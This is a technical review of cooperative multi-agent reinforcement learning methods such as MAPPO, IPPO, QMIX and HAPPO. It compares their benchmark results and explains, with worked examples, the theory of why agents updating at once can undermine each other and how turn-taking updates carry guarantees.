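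The multi-agent version, MAPPO, applies this objective to every agent and averages the results. The agents usually share one policy network, and they also share a critic that receives information about the whole game during training. Independent PPO (IPPO) is even simpler because its critic receives only what the agent itself observes. Each agent then learns as though the others were part of the environment.

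In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested IPPO on 16 SMAC maps with only light tuning. It beat QMIX on three of the difficult maps, even though it looks like a poor choice in theory because it ignores the non-stationarity that the other learners cause. Without clipping, it did badly on all six maps they checked, and lowering the learning rate didn't compensate. They suggest that clipping helps because it prevents sudden policy changes, which would disrupt the other agents' learning.

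A few months later, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) published the study that did most to establish MAPPO, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. They noticed that academic researchers had largely neglected PPO in the belief that it needed too much data. They compared MAPPO and IPPO with leading methods on four sets of tests, all on one desktop machine with a single graphics card. They searched just as widely for good settings for their own versions of the main rival methods.

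QMIX also won more than 90% of its battles on 15 of the 23 SMAC maps, so most of the difference came from the harder maps. The table shows median win rates, in per cent, on four of them.

| Battle | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units against 8 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| 6 units against 24 weaker ones | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| 27 units against 30 | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| 8 units against 9 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

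In a simulated football exercise with three attackers, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. IPPO matched MAPPO in two-player Hanabi, but with five players it averaged 20.8 points to MAPPO's 23.0. MAPPO's shared critic therefore seems to matter more in larger groups, at least in that game.

These are good results, with some reservations. Each SMAC figure comes from six training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For MAPPO in the battle of 8 against 9, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points. All the tests were cooperative and used a fixed set of actions, and nearly all had interchangeable agents. Yu and colleagues describe their work as primarily empirical and leave the theory to others.

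MAPPO's success also depended on its settings. People using PPO with a single agent commonly split each batch of data into 32 or 64 parts and train on them one at a time. When Yu and colleagues split the data into four parts, MAPPO failed on every map they tried. Users can evidently infer little from a method's name about how well a particular version will work. On the map with 6 against 24, an early version of MAPPO won none of its battles, according to published results that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared with IPPO's. In the later study by Yu and colleagues, MAPPO won 98 to 100% there.

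### What later tests confirmed

Newer designs have overtaken both methods on benchmark scores. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) used a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and reported better results than MAPPO in StarCraft, football and robot control. A more recent design, Sable, keeps a running memory of the game. *Oryx* (2025) explains that the computation Sable needs grows only in proportion to the number of agents. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls Sable state of the art.

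MAPPO is still a good method to try first. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested eleven algorithms on tasks without opponents and found MAPPO among the four most consistent. QMIX was mediocre overall, and several methods that had done best in StarCraft or football failed on other tasks. But even the consistent methods had large gaps in performance, as some of the average scores show.

| Task | QMIX | MAPPO | MAA2C |
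|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 agents on a large grid | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Cooking in a cramped kitchen | 0 | 280 | 287 |
| Cooking in a kitchen with unequal sides | 300 | 0.3 | 488 |
| Two-player cooperative Pong | 200 | 13 | −0.3 |

MAPPO scored almost as high as the best method in one kitchen but almost nothing in the other. QMIX failed completely in the first kitchen, and its score of 300 in the second is an average of runs that differed by hundreds of points. Each method had five runs per kitchen, mostly with standard settings, so better tuning might raise some of the low scores.

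Other recent tests also produced conflicting rankings. In *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, MAPPO and IPPO were both strong in most scenarios, but IPPO did better in three, despite having less information during training. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) found QMIX the best of three methods at delivering packages in simulation, while Papadopoulos and colleagues found that it scored almost zero on their warehouse tasks. The two studies used different versions of the task. Tuning may also explain part of the difference, since *MARL Warehouse Robots* reports that default settings fail.

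The most surprising ranking is in *Certifying cooperation* (2026), where agents had to reach an exit alive. VDN came first of five methods over 30 runs each, and QMIX, which was designed to improve on VDN, came last. MAPPO, however, improved the least during training. Training lasted only a million steps, a tenth of the limit in Yu and colleagues' StarCraft tests, and longer training might have changed the order.

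### How PPO outlived its explanation

The original explanation of why PPO works turned out to be largely wrong. Its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), keeps each new policy close to the old one, because estimates made under the old policy are reliable only for policies near it. TRPO measures the distance by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An idealised version of TRPO never makes the policy worse. But TRPO needs heavy computation, and PPO's developers offered clipping as a way to get the same effect with less computation.

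*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proved that clipping bounds neither the ratio r nor the KL divergence. Clipping removes the incentive to move r further once it leaves the permitted range, but it doesn't pull r back. Each update starts with identical new and old policies, so r is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. A large first step can therefore take r outside the range. In experiments reported in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. The average KL divergence stayed small in well-tuned runs, so PPO often kept the new policy close to the old one, though clipping alone couldn't ensure this.

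They also asked why PPO scored higher. The standard PPO program contained nine additions that its original paper hardly mentioned, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The researchers ran PPO and TRPO with and without such additions on three simulated walking and hopping robots, and averaged the rewards over at least 80 trained agents in each case.

| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
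|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, plain | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with extras but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extras improved both algorithms on every robot, and usually made more difference than the choice between PPO and TRPO. On the humanoid, TRPO with the extras was better than PPO.

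The case against clipping is weaker than some later accounts suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that PPO without clipping performed indistinguishably from the full algorithm in the experiment. That matches the humanoid results, but the version without clipping scored clearly lower on the walker. IPPO also needed clipping in StarCraft. This may be because clipping also limits how fast each agent's partners change when several agents learn at once. Yu and colleagues suggest the same explanation, but neither group tested it directly.

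Kuba and colleagues offered a better theory in 2022. They write that recent studies had "formally rejected" the trust-region account, and report that PPO belongs to a broader class of algorithms called mirror learning. Every algorithm in this class provably improves the policy at each update and converges to the best one. But the proof is about an ideal version in which each update fully maximises its objective, and it doesn't cover the programming details that mattered so much in the robot experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, teaches that PPO's implementation is part of the algorithm.

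### The case for judging by results

Someone who thinks good results are enough can make a strong case from this history. PPO came out in 2017, and two years later a system trained with it beat the Dota 2 champions, while researchers were finding that the accepted trust-region explanation for its success was wrong. Anyone who had insisted on a sound theory first would have waited about five years. People who trusted PPO because of the trust-region argument were relying on a mistake, and did well only because the test results were reliable.

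Theory was also a poor guide to which methods to try. IPPO does nothing to address non-stationarity, yet it beat methods designed to deal with it. Variants of QMIX that could represent more games did no better than the original. In some scenarios, a critic with information about the whole game has no advantage over one without it, although in theory it should.

One reason is that people often use the methods where the assumptions behind the proofs are false. For instance, the improvement theorem of Zhong and colleagues assumes full information and exact advantages, but a unit in SMAC sees only its own surroundings, and even the Amazon problem with ten destinations has billions of joint actions. We may learn little from such a theorem about the agents people use.

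Testing can also measure what users want. A warehouse manager wants fewer packages going round again, and Liu and colleagues could estimate that number directly with a simulator and four years of arrival records. A proof that the agents reach an equilibrium would not have provided that estimate, and the equilibrium might have been a bad one, like the one where both hunters settle for hare.

Cornelisse (2026), who spent three years on simulation and self-play for autonomous driving, describes a practical version of this approach in *Training artificial electric fish in under a minute*. She writes that fast simulation and simple methods like PPO are "remarkably effective", given a clearly specified objective, a sufficiently accurate model of the environment and lots of samples. These conditions are demanding, since road users, for instance, follow unwritten conventions that are hard to simulate.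 But an engineer can often check these conditions more easily than the assumptions of a convergence proof.

### Failures nobody could predict

Critics can reply that the people who used these methods couldn't say in advance where the methods would fail. No one could have predicted from MAPPO's excellent results in StarCraft and football that it would be nearly useless in one kitchen and fine in another. Its developers could give good advice about settings, but they couldn't describe the tasks on which it works. Kuba and colleagues note that MAPPO has no guarantee of improvement or convergence, so a user has no theorem to rely on when a new task differs from the old ones.

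One defence of judging by results is that tests found these failures, so users should test more widely and on their own task. Testers can also record more than a single score. In *Certifying cooperation*, agents trained with MAPPO behaved recklessly, and one died in 94% of episodes, while those trained with QMIX were passive and ran out of time in 68%. A user who must avoid accidents would much prefer QMIX, even though it ranked last overall. *Coordination Matters* (2026) similarly counts conflicts between agents and time spent idle alongside the return. Engstrom and colleagues go further and ask researchers to work out what each part of an algorithm does, which can reveal, without a proof, why a method works.

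Wider testing still depends on the testers thinking of the right conditions. The Amazon researchers had trained a policy that beat the rules often used in the company's warehouses, but it did much worse in simulation when the pattern of arriving packages changed. They improved it by sorting their records into 21 groups by time of year and training for the worst case among them. The new policy also handled patterns outside its training data better than the old one, but no finite set of tests can cover every possible pattern.

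A proof wouldn't have removed this problem, because its assumptions about arriving packages could also turn out false. But the assumptions would have been written down, and the warehouse staff could have checked each day's packages against them. A test score comes with no list of assumptions, so users may not learn that conditions have changed until the policy starts to fail. In a sorting warehouse, failure mostly means that packages go round again. The case for relying on results is much weaker where the first failure could injure someone.

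## The case for guarantees: agents that learn at once can undo each other's progress

When a learning method's first failure could injure someone, some researchers want a proof before they trust it. Kuba and colleagues object that researchers have "studied only empirically" how well the field's practical algorithms work. Zhong and colleagues write that IPPO and MAPPO came from intuition and experiments, and that "the lack of theory compromises their trustworthiness for important usage". Both papers support their concerns with small games in which each agent makes a change that looks sensible individually, but the combined changes leave the group worse off.

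### Who asks for guarantees, and why

One reason to want guarantees is safety. Zhang and colleagues call provably safe learning difficult but necessary for some applications, such as self-driving cars and robots. They add that safety is harder to guarantee with several agents, because the requirement has to cover the agents' combined actions.

Guarantees also matter because training can be long and expensive. Mazumdar (2025), in the lecture slides *2025 ICTS Bootcamp Part 1*, points out that famous systems needed more than ten million games of Go, or 200 years' worth of StarCraft, and over a month on dedicated servers. Anyone paying for a training run of that size would like to know in advance that it will make progress. Kuba and colleagues also mention convenience, since researchers who already know that a method is correct can spend their time implementing it well.

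The theory these researchers want is mostly missing. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, estimate that it lags about ten years behind the theory of single-agent learning, and a later revision that covers work from 2024 repeats the figure. The figure is an unmeasured judgement, but others agree that the theory lags. The abstract of Mazumdar's tutorial describes the field as "relatively under-explored theoretically" despite its successes.

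These papers are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Yang and Wang both co-wrote the paper by Kuba and colleagues, and Yang, Kuba and Feng also worked on the one by Zhong and colleagues. Both of those papers present new algorithms with proofs, so their writers had a reason to stress what the older methods lack, though readers can check their examples by hand. Their proofs also concern training, while the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues call necessary concerns safety in use.

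### Two sensible changes, one bad result

Two robots meet at a narrow door. Each can wait (action 0) or go (action 1). They share a reward of 2 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait, and −1 if both go and collide.

| | Agent 2: 0 (wait) | Agent 2: 1 (go) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 0 (wait) | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1: 1 (go) | 2 | −1 |

Only the numbers in this robot example come from Kuba and colleagues. Suppose each agent currently waits with probability 0.8. Exactly one of them goes 32% of the time, and both go 4% of the time, so the expected reward is 0.32 × 2 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.6.

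Each agent now looks for a better policy, assuming its partner won't change. Waiting earns 2 when the partner goes, so its expected reward is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Going earns 2 when the partner waits and −1 when the partner goes, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. Going is better, so both agents switch to always going. They then collide every time, and the reward drops from 0.6 to −1, the worst result in the game.

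The same thing happens whenever both agents wait with a probability above 0.6. If the partner waits with probability p, waiting is worth 2(1 − p) and going is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. Going is better when 3p − 1 > 2 − 2p, which simplifies to p > 0.6.

More training with the same rule doesn't help. Once both agents always go, each could get 2 instead of −1 by waiting while the other goes, so both switch to waiting and get 0. Then going looks better again, and the reward alternates between −1 and 0 forever. The agents would have done better to keep their original policies.

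If the agents change one at a time, the problem disappears. Agent 1 switches to going, which raises the expected reward to 1.4. Agent 2 then responds to agent 1's new behavior. Waiting is now worth 2 and going is worth −1, so agent 2 always waits, and the reward reaches 2, the highest possible. A family of algorithms with proven guarantees builds on taking turns in this way.

### How much depends on the size of the step

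The example makes both agents jump straight to the action that looks best, which popular methods don't do. With a smaller change, such as both agents lowering their probability of waiting from 0.8 to 0.7, the expected reward rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The reward would fall below 0.6 only if both agents lowered that probability below 0.4 in a single update.

PPO's clipping prevents the collapse here, but it doesn't ensure monotonic improvement, even with exact advantages. With ε at 0.2, an agent has no incentive to lower its probability of waiting below 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If both agents stop there, their reward rises to about 0.79. But 0.64 is still above the threshold of 0.6, so at the next update both lower the probability again, to about 0.51, and the reward falls to 0.76.

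These two agents also get stuck. They start out identical and always change in the same way, so they end up hovering around a probability of 0.6, where the reward is 0.8. They can reach a reward of 2 only if one of them becomes the one that goes. A small difference between them, which usually arises by chance in real training, would grow until that happened.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives another example in which every agent keeps its new policy close to its old one and the joint return still falls. A limit on each agent is weaker than it looks because the changes add up. When agents choose their actions independently, the KL divergence between the old and new joint policies is the sum of the individual divergences, so if ten agents each reach the limit, the joint divergence is ten times that limit. Tighter limits for larger teams would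 help but would slow learning.

Zhong and colleagues use a game with continuous actions to show what a large step does. Agent 1 picks a number a₁, agent 2 picks a number a₂, and both receive the reward r = a₁ · a₂. The slope of the reward is a₂ for agent 1 and a₁ for agent 2. To update, each agent therefore multiplies the other's number by a step size η and adds the result to its own number.

Suppose the agents start at a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, where the reward is −1. Agent 1 can raise the reward by lowering its number, and agent 2 can do so by raising its own, as long as the other stays put. If both move at once, the new reward is −(1 − η)². The table compares this with letting agent 1 move first and agent 2 respond to the new value.

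| Step size η | Reward after both move at once | Reward after moving in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | −4 | 14 |

With a step size of 3, agent 1 goes to −2 and agent 2 goes to 2. They have swapped signs and moved further apart, so the reward is four times as bad. With a step size of 0.5, moving at the same time is safe and slightly better than taking turns. No starting point in this game leads to a loss unless the step size is above 2.

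More generally, when agents share a reward and have smooth policies, the reward goes up if each agent takes a small enough step along the reward's true slope, even when they all move together. How small the steps must be depends on how much each agent's best move changes with the others' moves, which is easy to calculate for a₁ · a₂ and very hard for a team of neural networks.

### When every agent has the same policy

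Parameter sharing is the default in MAPPO, and it seems to avoid some of these conflicts because there is only one policy to update. But Kuba and colleagues show that it can severely reduce the team's reward. In their example, an even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team gets a reward of 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can easily get 1 every time.

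Agents that share a policy and cannot tell themselves apart must all choose 1 with the same probability p. There are two winning patterns, each with probability pⁿᐟ²(1 − p)ⁿᐟ². This is highest when p is one half, so the best shared policy earns 2/2ⁿ. That is half of the optimum for two agents, an eighth for four and about 0.2% for ten. More training cannot improve on these figures. The robots at the door have a milder version of the problem, since a shared policy can earn them at most 0.8 out of a possible 2.

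An obvious fix is to give every agent an identity label as an extra input. One network can then learn the rule "choose 0 if your number is in the first half, otherwise choose 1", which earns the full reward and removes the trap in this game. In other environments, different observations can serve the same purpose, since two robots standing in different places already have different inputs.

Zhong and colleagues accept that labels help but report that learning still suffers when agents differ in abilities and goals, because training the network for one agent interferes with what it has learned for another. One compromise is to share parameters only among similar agents, but the engineer then has to know beforehand which agents are similar. Sharing also requires the agents to have the same kinds of observations and actions. Engineers can pad mismatched inputs with blanks, but Zhong and colleagues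 find this inelegant and not always possible.

Kuba and colleagues went further in 2022 and concluded that algorithms with a shared policy "should not be applied to complex problems". The example shows only that a shared policy without labels fails at a task designed to require different roles, which doesn't support that conclusion. MAPPO did very well with a shared policy in StarCraft battles that are far more complex. A year later, Zhong and colleagues said more cautiously that sharing could limit performance and applicability.

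A user who worries about shared policies can run MAPPO with a separate policy for each agent, but the agents then update at the same time without accounting for each other's changes, like the robots at the door. Kuba and colleagues argue that changing the settings of existing methods only trades one of these weaknesses for the other. Identity labels are a partial solution, but they don't guarantee improvement either.

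### Noise from teammates

So far every agent has known exactly how good its actions are. In practice it has to estimate this from experience, which is harder in a larger team. When the team does well, an agent can't easily tell whether its own action helped or its partners were lucky. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose n agents each toss a coin to choose +1 or −1, and they share a reward equal to the sum of their choices. Agent 1 should learn to choose +1, which gives a reward 2 higher than choosing −1, but the other agents' choices add random noise with a variance of n − 1. A policy gradient estimate from one round is right on average, but its standard deviation is √(n − 1) times its mean. The standard deviation equals the mean with two agents and is ten times the mean with 101, so in the larger team agent 1 needs 100 rounds to get an estimate as reliable as one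 round gives in a team of two.

Kuba and colleagues cite a proof that the variance of these gradient estimates grows linearly with the number of agents. The derivation in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) compares an estimate that uses the value of the whole joint action with one that uses the value of the agent's own action, averaged over what its partners might do. The difference in variance comes from the partners' random choices. This extra variance is a drawback of centralised training, which otherwise helps by taking the partners' actions into account. Averaging is an imperfect solution because the agent has to learn the average from experience, and the average goes out of date whenever the partners change.

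Noise makes an otherwise safe step risky, since even a small step can lower the return if it goes in the wrong direction. The data needed for equally reliable estimates grows roughly linearly with the number of agents, so ten times as many agents need roughly ten times as much data. This is fairly mild next to the exponential growth in the number of joint actions, and fast simulators have made data much easier to generate. The problem is more serious for robots that have to learn on real hardware.

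Some methods avoid much of this noise. MADDPG, an older method for continuous actions, uses policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, so its gradient estimates vary less. It also reuses old experience, so it needs less new data. However, Zhong and colleagues point out that its agents still ignore the updates their partners have just made.

### Opponents who chase each other

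Small, accurate steps are enough to make progress when agents share a reward, but they may not be when the agents' interests conflict. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point to player 2 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

Suppose player 1 favours heads. Player 2 learns to show tails, so player 1 learns to show tails too. Player 2 then moves to heads, player 1 follows, and they are back where they started. Each player keeps improving against the other's current policy, but neither makes lasting progress.

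The algebra is almost the same as in the game with the reward a₁ · a₂. Let a₁ and a₂ now stand for how far each player's probability of heads is above one half. Player 1's expected reward is 4a₁a₂ and player 2's is −4a₁a₂, so one player wants the product to be high and the other wants it to be low. If the step size η includes the factor of 4, an update at the same time gives

a₁′ = a₁ + ηa₂ and a₂′ = a₂ − ηa₁.

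Squaring and adding shows that a₁² + a₂², the squared distance from the equilibrium, grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every update. The players spiral outwards until one of them reaches a probability of 0 or 1. A smaller step slows the spiral but never reverses it. With η at 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 updates.

If the players take turns, with player 2 responding to player 1's new policy, the spiral stops widening (for any η below 2), but they keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it. The proofs for agents that update one after another apply to cooperative games, where the agents' goals don't conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe the convergence results for plain policy gradient methods in general games as mostly negative, and there are broader limits on what any learning method can guarantee.

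Yang and Wang note that self-play, in which two policies learn against each other by policy gradient, doesn't converge to a Nash equilibrium but has still worked in large video games. They also describe a strong method that researchers found with the help of the theory of cycling. It changes the rewards to discourage each policy from moving far from a reference policy, which it updates from time to time. In simple one-step games, this provably brings the players' latest policies close to an equilibrium. The full method has no such proof for games with many moves and hidden information, but it beat top human players at Stratego, a very large game of that kind.

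### Possible failures and frequent ones

The door game is a counterexample to the claim that agents must improve together if each improves against its partners' current policies. Matching pennies likewise refutes the hope that smaller steps will always lead to an equilibrium. But Kuba, Zhong and their co-authors constructed their games to produce failure, so the games show that failure is possible but not how often it happens on real tasks.

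A method's theoretical weaknesses don't reliably predict its results in larger tests. MAA2C, for instance, is a plain policy gradient method in which every agent follows the team's estimated advantage, without clipping. Kuba and colleagues list uncoordinated updates and high variance among its problems. Yet it beat MAPPO on three of four tasks in the results from Papadopoulos and colleagues given earlier.

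Agents also seem to disrupt each other in practice. One sign is that independent PPO needs clipping in StarCraft. If large steps were the whole problem, though, a lower learning rate should have worked too, and it didn't. Kuba and colleagues say that multi-agent methods often have unstable rewards or settle on poor policies. Noisy estimates, unlucky exploration and bad settings can all cause the same symptoms, so a falling return doesn't by itself show that the agents' updates conflicted.

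A more direct test would separate these causes. After each round of training, the experimenter could try each agent's new policy with its partners' old ones, then try all the new policies together. If each change helps when made alone but the team gets worse when they are combined, the agents have undone each other's progress. The share of updates where this happens would measure how common the problem is on that task.

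## Updating agents one at a time: a family of algorithms with proofs

The two robots at the door reached the best possible reward when they took turns changing their policies. Heterogeneous-agent reinforcement learning extends this turn-taking to cooperative games of any length. "Heterogeneous" means that each agent has its own policy network, so agents can differ in their observations, actions and roles. The first two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, appeared in 2021 in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Kuba and colleagues published a general template in 2022, and Zhong and colleagues then combined the theory, five algorithms and a large set of experiments in one paper.

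### Splitting the joint advantage

The proofs start from an identity, the multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma. Put the agents in any order and imagine that they reveal their actions one by one. Before anyone has revealed anything, the team's expected return is V(s). Once agent 1 reveals a₁, the expected return becomes Q(s, a₁), an average over what the other agents might do under their current policies. Once agent 2 reveals a₂, it becomes Q(s, a₁, a₂), and so on. Each agent's advantage, given the actions already revealed, is the change that its own action makes:

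Advⱼ(s, aⱼ | a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁) = Q(s, a₁, …, aⱼ) − Q(s, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁).

The lemma states that these changes add up to the advantage of the whole joint action:

Adv(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = Adv₁(s, a₁) + Adv₂(s, a₂ | a₁) + … + Advₙ(s, aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

In the proof, every intermediate Q appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) − V(s) remains.

The door game confirms this. Each robot again waits with probability 0.8, which gives an expected reward of 0.6. The expected reward rises to 1.4 if robot 1 goes and falls to 0.4 if robot 1 waits.

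| Robot 1, robot 2 | Robot 1's advantage | Robot 2's advantage, given robot 1's action | Sum | Actual reward minus 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go, wait | 0.8 | 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| go, go | 0.8 | −1 − 1.4 = −2.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| wait, go | −0.2 | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| wait, wait | −0.2 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Robots that update at the same time leave out the condition in the third column. Each calculates that going has an advantage of 0.8, which suggests a joint gain of 1.6, but the true joint gain if both go is −1.6.

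If each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage given the choices of the agents before it, the joint action also has a positive advantage. Zhong and colleagues stress that this holds in every cooperative Markov game, whereas QMIX can represent only some sets of rewards.

### An update that can't lower the return

Choosing better actions in the states the team now visits isn't quite enough, because a new policy also leads the team to different states. TRPO's theory handles this for one agent with a penalty on large changes, and the lemma lets the same bound cover a team. If the agents move from the joint policy π to a new one, π̄, then

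J(π̄) ≥ J(π) + Σₘ (Lₘ − C · Dₘ), with C = 4γ · max|Adv| / (1 − γ)².

Here Lₘ is the expected advantage of agent m's new policy, given the new policies of the agents before it, summed over the states the old joint policy visits. Dₘ is the maximum KL divergence between agent m's old and new policies across all states.

The ideal algorithm makes the right-hand side as large as it can, one agent at a time:

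1. The program computes the advantage of every joint action in every state, and uses the largest to set C.
2. It draws a random order of the agents.
3. The first agent picks the policy that maximises its own term, L₁ − C · D₁, while the others keep their old policies.
4. Each later agent does the same, but judges its actions against the new policies of the agents before it and the old policies of those after it.
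5. After the last agent's turn, the program goes back to step 1 with the new joint policy.

An agent can always make its term zero by keeping its old policy. Since it picks the policy that maximizes its term, the term is never negative, and neither is the sum, so J(π̄) ≥ J(π). This is the monotonic improvement theorem, and it holds for any order in which the agents update.

The guaranteed steps can be tiny. Suppose γ is 0.99, the largest advantage is 1, and one agent chooses with equal probability between two actions whose advantages are +1 and −1 in every state. C is then 39,600, and the best update under the bound raises the probability of the good action from 50% to about 50.13%. In a one-step game like the door, γ is effectively zero, so the penalty disappears and the robots can switch completely from one action to another in a single update.

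The second theorem is that every joint policy the process keeps approaching is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The return never falls and has an upper limit, so the gains from each round must shrink towards zero. Suppose the joint policy kept returning close to one where some agent could still gain by changing alone. That agent has a fixed chance of going first in each round, and whoever goes first responds to everyone else's current policy. The KL penalty can't block its gain, because for a small enough change the penalty is much smaller than the gain. The agent would therefore keep producing gains above some fixed size, which is impossible if the gains shrink towards zero.

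The random order matters in this argument because it gives every agent a chance to go first. The theorem doesn't show that a fixed order would fail.

### HATRPO and HAPPO

No program can compute the advantage of every joint action in a large game or check the KL divergence in every state. HATRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit δ on the KL divergence between an agent's old and new policies, averaged over the states in the data. It estimates the best update direction from samples, computes the largest step the limit allows, and shortens the step if necessary. HAPPO is simpler and uses PPO's clipping instead of the limit.

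Both account for the changes earlier agents have made by reweighting old experience, which avoids collecting new experience after every turn. Suppose robot 1 used to go 20% of the time and now goes half the time. Robot 2's update then gives a weight of 2.5 (0.5/0.2) to each past occasion when robot 1 went, and 0.625 (0.5/0.8) to each occasion when it waited. Before the reweighting, going was worth 1.4 to robot 2 and waiting 0.4. Afterward, going is worth 0.5 and waiting 1, so waiting is now the better choice for robot 2.

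In a larger team, the weight is the product of these ratios for every agent that has already updated. HAPPO multiplies the estimated joint advantage by this weight and uses the result in PPO's objective. The team needs only one estimate of the joint advantage, whereas MADDPG trains a separate critic for each agent.

### The mirror-learning template

The original proofs covered the ideal algorithm, and HATRPO and HAPPO were only approximations to it. Kuba and colleagues wanted a theorem about the objectives that programmers actually use. Their template, heterogeneous-agent mirror learning, keeps the turn-taking and the random order but leaves three parts for the designer to choose:

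- The drift is a cost for moving away from the old policy. It must never be negative, and it must be zero and flat at the old policy, so that very small changes cost almost nothing.
- The neighbourhood is the set of policies an agent may move to. It must include everything within some small distance of the old policy.
- The sampling distribution determines how much each state counts. It must give every state some weight and change smoothly with the policy.

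Zhong and colleagues describe five algorithms in which agents take turns, each picking the policy in its neighbourhood with the highest expected advantage minus drift. HAA2C is a turn-taking version of the plain policy gradient method MAA2C, HADDPG of MADDPG, and HATD3 of an improved successor to MADDPG.

| Algorithm | Drift | Neighbourhood | States that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HATRPO | none | policies within the KL limit | those the current policy visits |
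| HAPPO | whatever clipping takes off the objective | all policies | those the current policy visits |
| HAA2C | none | all policies | those the current policy visits |
| HADDPG, HATD3 | none | all policies | those in stored past experience |

The main theorem extends both guarantees, monotonic improvement and convergence to equilibria, to every algorithm built this way. The improvement guarantee no longer requires the enormous constant C. If the new policies have an expected joint advantage of at least zero in every state, the return can't fall, whichever states the team visits.

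### What the theorem needs

The theorem has demanding conditions:

- **Every agent sees the full state.** Zhong and colleagues assume this because the general problem with partial information can take more than exponential time to solve. In their programs, the agents act on partial observations, sometimes with a network that remembers earlier ones.
- **The advantages are exact** for every state and every joint action.
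- **Each agent finds the exact maximum** of its objective on its turn. The programs take a few gradient steps on a sample instead.
- **Training never ends**, because the agents are certain to approach an equilibrium only in the limit.

The agents must also share a reward and have separate policies, which the programs can easily arrange. The deep-learning versions don't meet the four conditions in the list. Their estimates are noisy, and the theorem doesn't specify how much error is tolerable. The claim that HAPPO "guarantees monotonic improvement" therefore applies to an ideal version that nobody can run on a large game.

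Even the ideal version may converge to a poor equilibrium. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. If their choices match, they earn 5, 10 or 20, depending on the action, and if not, they lose 20. When both start out choosing the first action 60% of the time, updating one at a time leads them to the reward of 5.

### The original experiments

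Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithms on six sets of tasks. StarCraft was the least favourable, since most of its units are alike and gain little from separate policies. The table gives median win rates, in per cent, from at least three training runs. The last row comes from SMACv2, a harder and more random version of the benchmark.

| Battle | HAPPO | HATRPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
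| 8 units against 9 | 83.8 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 92.2 |
| 27 units against 30 | 76.6 | 93.8 | 80.0 | 45.3 |
| 6 units against 24 weaker ones | 92.5 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 82.8 |
| 6 units against 8 | 76.2 | 78.8 | 85.0 | 92.2 |
| 10 Zerg units against 11 | 16.2 | 19.3 | 29.7 | 25.0 |

HAPPO had a higher win rate than MAPPO on only five of the 15 maps. HATRPO did better, with seven wins and two ties. Many of the differences are within the spread between runs, so "near parity" is a fair description. QMIX's 92% in the battle of 6 against 8 is surprising, because it won only 9% there in the study that popularised MAPPO. Training on this map lasted 40 million steps, four times the earlier limit, which may explain the difference.

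Results were better in Google's football simulator, where HAPPO scored more often than MAPPO in all five exercises, over six runs each. The gap was only half a percentage point in one exercise but reached 11 points in the hard counterattack, where HAPPO scored in 88.1% of attempts, MAPPO in 77.4% and QMIX in 3.2%. MAPPO's runs varied a lot in that exercise, and the gap is about twice its standard error, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

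The most striking result came from a simulated humanoid robot whose 17 agents each controlled a different part of the body. HAPPO learned to walk, while MAPPO learned nothing useful in any of three runs. On five robot tasks with fewer agents, HAPPO generally did better, though Zhong and colleagues say the margins were not very large.

Updating agents one at a time added little to training time in these tests. With six agents, HAPPO's updates took about twice as long as MAPPO's, but updating is a small part of training, so whole runs took 8 to 9% longer. HATRPO can be far slower. Matsunaga and colleagues left it out of their SMACv2 comparison because they estimated that training would take up to 40 days.

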